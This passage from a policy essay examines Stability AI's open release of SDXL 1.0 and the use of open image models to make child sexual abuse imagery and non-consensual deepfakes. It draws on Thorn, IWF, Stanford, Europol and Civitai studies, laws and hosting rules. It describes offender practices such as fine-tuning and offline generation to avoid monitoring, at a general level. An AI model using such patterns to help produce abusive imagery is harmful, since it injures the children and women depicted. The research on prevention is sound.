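Critics had made the opposite case about the first Stable Diffusion. Casper, Christoffersen and Yew argued that it let people produce sexual images of specific people with almost no effort, for blackmail or harassment. They said OpenAI's and Stability AI's efforts to prevent misuse had "foreseeably failed" and that both companies shared responsibility for the harm. They included OpenAI because its DALL-E 2 had prompted other developers to build similar models. Gupta, the founder of the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, told TechCrunch that developers should plan for the whole life of a system, including monitoring after release and controls that would limit harm "even in worst-case scenarios".

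SDXL 1.0 fails Gupta's test almost by design. If Stability AI learned that a certain kind of prompt produced abusive pictures, it could change the filter on Clipdrop the same day, but it could do nothing about the downloaded copies.

Stability AI's comparison with open-source software fails when people misuse a model deliberately. The company told the Senate that Linux, the open-source operating system, runs on US Navy submarines. People who run Linux want its security holes fixed because the holes endanger them. Someone who uses an image model to humiliate a former partner isn't endangered by its flaws and doesn't want them fixed. Openness can still help others find the problem, and it lets well-meaning developers add safeguards to their own products. A bias that embarrasses an advertising agency is likely to get fixed, but the ability to make fake nude images of a classmate will remain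 in every copy whose owner wants it.

### Marginal risk

Defenders of open models reply that critics should count only the marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing tools already allow. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and other researchers have developed this idea into a general framework for judging open models. Stability AI appealed to a similar intuition when it compared its models with Photoshop.

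The reply has some force when applied to SDXL. Stable Diffusion 1.5 had been public for nine months, needed less memory and already had a large community making fine-tuned versions, so someone who wanted to make sexual deepfakes in July 2023 didn't need SDXL. If SDXL's training data really was more strictly filtered, the older model may even have been the better choice, at least at first.

But the company's own claims for SDXL make it hard to argue that the release added nothing. Its users preferred the new model to the old ones by a wide margin, its researchers found that the refiner improves human faces, and the company advertised easier fine-tuning in its launch post. In the May letter, Stability AI had listed a model's size and how far people can customize it among the factors that affect risk, and SDXL was riskier than its predecessors by both criteria.

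The choice of baseline also matters. Version 1.5 was available as a comparison partly because Stability AI had provided the computing power for it. If each release is acceptable as long as it is only slightly more harmful than the last, a developer can justify a long series of releases without ever defending their combined harm. The benefits of a new release are also smaller when measured against existing models, because researchers who wanted to study bias in an open image model already had several.

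A direct comparison would settle the question for SDXL. Testers could have measured how much time and skill, and how many photos, it took to make a convincing picture of a consenting volunteer with SDXL and with version 1.5, and how readily each model produced sexual content. Stability AI was already running the older models alongside SDXL for its preference study.

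## What researchers of abuse imagery and deepfakes found

No researcher appears to have run that comparison, or to have assessed the SDXL 1.0 launch post or release specifically. Most studies of AI-made abuse imagery treat Stable Diffusion as a family or focus on version 1.5, and the main study of deepfake models counts models derived from SDXL together with those derived from other versions. The exception is Europol, the EU's police agency, which in March 2026 named SDXL among the models that makers of AI CSAM use most.

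### Warnings in 2023

A month before the launch, Thiel, Stroebel and Portnoff (2023) warned in *Generative ML and CSAM* that people were using open-source image models to make CSAM. They expected images indistinguishable from photographs to be common "in the very near future". They wrote for the Stanford Internet Observatory, a university group that studied the misuse of technology, and Thorn, a nonprofit that builds tools against child sexual abuse. According to Stanford Internet Observatory's *New report finds generative machine learning exacerbates online sexual exploitation*, they thought the misuse would get worse unless many groups acted, and proposed technical safeguards and ways for companies and policymakers to work together. These measures were for both existing and future models. SDXL was still in its research preview, so Stability AI had time to consider them before the full release.

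Thorn sampled online communities dedicated to child sexual abuse and found that photorealistic AI images made up less than 1% of the CSAM files shared there in June 2023. Thorn's *Mitigating the risk of generative AI models creating Child Sexual Abuse Materials*, a case study from November 2024, still puts the share at around 1%. But the proportion of AI images that looked photorealistic rose from about 66% in the first sample to 82.8% in the later one. Offenders were still making most of the AI images with models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5, so SDXL was probably not the main cause of the rise.

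The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British nonprofit that finds child abuse images online and gets them removed, examined one dark-web forum in September 2023. Its report *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023) records that users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images there in one month. The IWF selected the 11,108 that seemed most likely to be criminal, and twelve analysts spent a combined 87.5 hours assessing them, less than half a minute per image. They judged 2,562 to be criminal "pseudo-photographs", which British law treats like indecent photographs of children, and another 416 to be "prohibited images", a category that mostly covers cartoons and drawings. Together these were about 27% of the images assessed.

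These figures cover AI images in general rather than those from any one model, and the forum doesn't represent the whole internet. The IWF said that AI material was still a small part of its work. It was more worried about how fast that part could grow, because offenders could legally download everything they needed and then generate images offline, where nobody could detect them.

The IWF therefore wanted regulators to oversee AI models before companies sell them or make them open-source. It also asked search engines to stop listing fine-tuned models known to be linked to CSAM. The IWF called image software "a neutral tool", much like Stability AI's comparison with paintbrushes and Photoshop, but it did not conclude that only the user is responsible.

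### Abuse images in LAION-5B

In December 2023, *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) reported many hundreds of known CSAM images in LAION-5B, the source of the training images for early Stable Diffusion models. An interview with Thiel, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023), puts the number of verified images at more than 1,000. The images came from a wide range of websites, including mainstream social media, according to Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

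LAION-5B contains web addresses and captions, not the pictures, so Thiel could examine it without downloading or viewing any abuse images. The researchers submitted addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may legally look at such material, then checked the matches. About 30% of the addresses the researchers tried no longer worked, so the count was too low. Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the true number was two to five times as high.

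LAION had tried to filter the collection, partly with keywords. Thiel told Hendrix that some of the keywords were poorly chosen, and that LAION could have removed every known abuse image with help from a child-safety organization. In PBS's *Study shows AI image generators are being trained on explicit photos*, Thiel also blamed competition, saying that companies had "effectively rushed to market" many AI projects.

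Even several thousand images would be a tiny fraction of a collection of almost six billion, and they may not be the main reason version 1.5 can produce CSAM. According to Thorn, a model can acquire that ability by learning from CSAM directly or by combining adult pornography with ordinary pictures of children, the risk Emad Mostaque had cited when Stability AI filtered version 2.0. Thiel said developers had trained the early models on both pornography and pictures of children, and called version 1.5 a "toxic base-level model". His report recommended that people stop distributing models based on version 1.5 unless they had added safety measures.

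The finding does not show whether SDXL's training data contained CSAM. Stability AI has not published that data, so outsiders can't repeat Thiel's search on it. Thiel acknowledged that the study was possible only because LAION had published its collection, and suspected that other image generators had the same problem to varying degrees. The finding is therefore a weak argument for secrecy, since a developer that keeps its training data private avoids this kind of scandal whether or not the data is clean.

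Runway released version 1.5, but Stability AI supplied computing power for it. According to Thorn, Stability AI and Hugging Face had also funded the creation of LAION-5B.

### Why offenders stayed with version 1.5

In November 2024, Thorn found that Stable Diffusion 1.5 was still the most popular base model among people dedicated to the sexual abuse of children. SDXL had been public for sixteen months by then, and users in Stability AI's own tests had strongly preferred its images.

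Thorn considers the training data one reason why Stable Diffusion 1.5 is "a uniquely high risk". If Stability AI filtered SDXL's data well, offenders would have found the new model less useful as released.

But offenders rarely use a model as released. Thorn found that they favored versions of 1.5 that other people had trained further on adult sexual images, and Europol (2026) likewise attributes AI CSAM to fine-tuned models rather than base models. Thorn concedes that properly cleaning the training data for version 1.5 would probably have had limited effect unless the hobbyists who modified the model had been equally careful. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse* (2025) concludes that current filtering methods give "no protection to open-weight models". This finding is about filtering methods in general and does not come from a test of Stability AI's filter for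 SDXL.

Hardware probably mattered too. Europol reports that, judging by offenders' forum posts, version 1.5 appeals to beginners and people whose computers can't easily run a larger model like SDXL.

Existing add-ons also gave people a reason to keep using version 1.5. Europol observes that the more popular a model is, the more LoRAs people make for it. A LoRA trained for version 1.5 doesn't work with SDXL. In July 2023, SDXL produced better pictures but had almost no add-ons, while version 1.5 had nine months' worth.

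By March 2026, Europol listed SDXL and FLUX alongside Stable Diffusion 1.5 as the base models most popular with makers of AI CSAM on the dark web. Black Forest Labs, founded by former Stability AI engineers, released FLUX in August 2024. Europol's note doesn't give each model's share of use, so it doesn't show whether SDXL has overtaken version 1.5. It also doesn't specify SDXL 1.0, but offenders are almost certainly using that version or models derived from it.

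This slow change is easier to explain by hardware and add-ons than by filtering alone, because computers get cheaper and add-ons accumulate, including ones that restore what a filter removed. Filtering may have delayed offenders' move to SDXL but did not prevent it.

It is harder to say whether SDXL increased the total harm, because people who now use it could have stayed with version 1.5. Europol writes that the improvement of open models is the main force behind the rapid development of AI CSAM, although the people who modify them also matter. This is a police assessment rather than a measurement, but it counts against the claim that a better model adds no harm if a worse one is already available.

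The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF)'s *Harm without limits* (2026) reports that open-source systems remain "the tool of choice" for offenders. It refers to Stable Diffusion without specifying a version. In 2025 the IWF assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic child sexual abuse. It identified 3,443 AI videos that year, up from 13 in 2024. SDXL makes only still images, so it can't by itself account for that increase.

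The same report gives the clearest evidence that it matters where a model runs. IWF analysts saw offenders on dark-web forums warning each other against cloud-based AI services because the companies might log what they did and trace them. Some forums banned users who tried to use such services. Hosted services don't prevent all abuse, and the IWF also describes chatbots and "nudify" apps on the ordinary web that require little skill. But the risk of being monitored deterred the offenders on these forums, and Stability AI gave up that deterrent for SDXL when it published the weights.

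### Deepfake models of real people

Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025), in *Deepfakes on Demand*, studied the models people use to make deepfakes rather than the pictures. They first collected the records of every model tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a popular site for sharing image models. Uploaders use the tag for models meant to depict an identifiable person. Across all base models, they found 34,439 of these deepfake model variants, with almost 15 million downloads since November 2022.

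About 2,800 people had uploaded the variants. One person uploaded 975, while roughly half uploaded only one each. The "Celebrity" tag was misleading in some cases, since one person depicted had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

A deepfake model variant isn't necessarily a tool for making NCII. Uploaders tagged 14.5% of the variants "sexy" but only 0.2% "nude". Hawkins and colleagues suspect that many uploaders avoided explicit labels because Civitai banned sexual images of real people. Some descriptions support this, including one that mentioned training on explicit pictures. For ethical reasons the researchers generated no images themselves, so they can't say how many variants people use for sexual pictures. Their total also omits models that people keep to themselves or share privately.

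The second part of the study compared Stable Diffusion with FLUX using 15,349 models on Civitai and Hugging Face, each classified by its name and description.

| Model family | Models examined | Deepfake variants | Civitai downloads of those variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 10,991 | 810 (7%) | 759,049 |
| FLUX | 4,358 | 1,271 (29%) | 721,705 |

Of the roughly 2,000 deepfake variants in this sample, 96% depicted women. The researchers found no sign that any of the people had consented.

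Hawkins and colleagues give no separate figure for SDXL. They searched for models with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in their names, which should have caught many SDXL variants but grouped them with other Stable Diffusion models. The search also missed any model named only after the person it depicts. They found fewer than 1,900 deepfake variants on Civitai, compared with more than 34,000 models with the "Celebrity" tag, so the percentages in the table may not hold for the whole site.

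SDXL was widely used. Its 1.0 base model and Stable Diffusion 1.5 were the two most popular Stable Diffusion models on Hugging Face, with five million downloads a month between them. Version 1.5 accounted for more than three million of these, leaving up to about two million for SDXL. Most of those downloads may have been harmless, because deepfake variants were a small minority of the Stable Diffusion models examined.

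The number of new deepfake variants on Civitai jumped in August 2024, the month FLUX came out. Hawkins and colleagues think FLUX's quality and ease of customization caused the jump. They mention no similar jump for SDXL's release in July 2023, when Civitai was only eight months old. During the project, Hawkins worked at Google DeepMind, which makes closed image generators, but the counts come from public records that other researchers can check.

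Some Civitai users also pay others to make what they want. In *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) analyzed 4,847 of these public requests, which Civitai calls "bounties", from October 2023 to January 2025, but did not sort them by base model. More than 60% were for a LoRA, which the buyer and others can reuse, rather than a finished picture. Nearly half involved adult content, a broad category that starts at partial nudity and graphic violence. The average payment for these adult-content requests was six dollars.

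Ghosh and colleagues confirmed that 323 of the requests, or about 7%, were for deepfakes of real people, and 289 of those were of women. Only 24 were openly for adult content, although a LoRA requested with an innocent description can still be used to make sexual pictures. When other users questioned the ethics of one request, the person who had posted it replied that the woman in the pictures was his wife. Civitai gave neither the other users nor the woman a way to check or dispute this.

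### Pledges, laws and hosting rules

In April 2024, nine months after the SDXL launch, Stability AI agreed to Safety by Design, a set of child-safety commitments organized by Thorn and the nonprofit All Tech Is Human. It promised to keep depictions of children separate from adult sexual content in its training data, test its models for their ability to produce child sexual abuse material, and release them in phases when the risks were unknown. It also promised to put a child-safety section in its model cards and to mark pictures as AI-generated by default.

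Stability AI's transparency report for the first year shows mixed progress. The company carried out stress tests but did not build marking into its openly released models. The SDXL 1.0 model card has no child-safety section. Portnoff writes in *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* that Thorn had recommended that every company report quarterly. Civitai agreed, while Stability AI promised to report once a year.

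Stability AI also helped write Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024). Thorn's case study, citing that paper, says companies and child-safety groups agree that hosts should withdraw any model capable of producing AI CSAM until it is fixed. Whether this rule covers SDXL depends on whether "capable" includes what a model can produce after offenders modify it. Europol's findings concern such modified versions, whereas Stability AI's clean test results are for its own models.

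New laws focus on the modified models. YJLC's *AI Child Sexual Abuse Material* reports that the UK's Crime and Policing Act 2026 makes it a crime to possess AI models that can create CSAM, or to create deepfakes of adults. The new offences are due to take effect on June 29, 2026. That description of the first offence could cover almost any open image model if read literally. The IWF describes it more narrowly as a ban on "CSA image-generators", which suggests that SDXL itself would remain legal but a version tuned to produce CSAM would not. The UK government also moved to let bodies such as the IWF test whether AI models can create CSAM.

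When the IWF wrote in March 2026, no US federal law explicitly banned such generators, although prosecutors could charge people who used them to produce CSAM. A US district court had recently ruled that the Constitution may protect purely private possession of AI CSAM. EU negotiators were discussing a directive that would ban making, fine-tuning, possessing or distributing AI models designed to produce CSAM.

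Hosting sites can act faster than legislatures, but they don't always enforce their own rules. Hugging Face already prohibited content depicting people without their consent when Hawkins and colleagues found almost 200 deepfake variants there. Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people but not the models for making them. In August 2024 it banned requests for depictions of real people, but Ghosh and colleagues found that the requests continued. In May 2025 it extended the ban to the whole site. Civitai seems to have been stricter about images of children. It reported blocking 400 attempts to upload models optimized for AI CSAM, and Hawkins and colleagues found no models there for photorealistic pictures of minors.

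Thiel argued in Fortune (2023) that "legitimate platforms" could stop offering version 1.5 for download. The original disappeared from Hugging Face in August 2024, after the AI safety specialists David Evan Harris and David Willner questioned the companies involved. Hugging Face told them it had not removed the model, and Thorn thinks Runway probably did. Civitai and GitHub appear to have kept their copies. Hugging Face must have had another copy too, because people were downloading version 1.5 from the site more than three million times a month when Hawkins and colleagues checked some months later.
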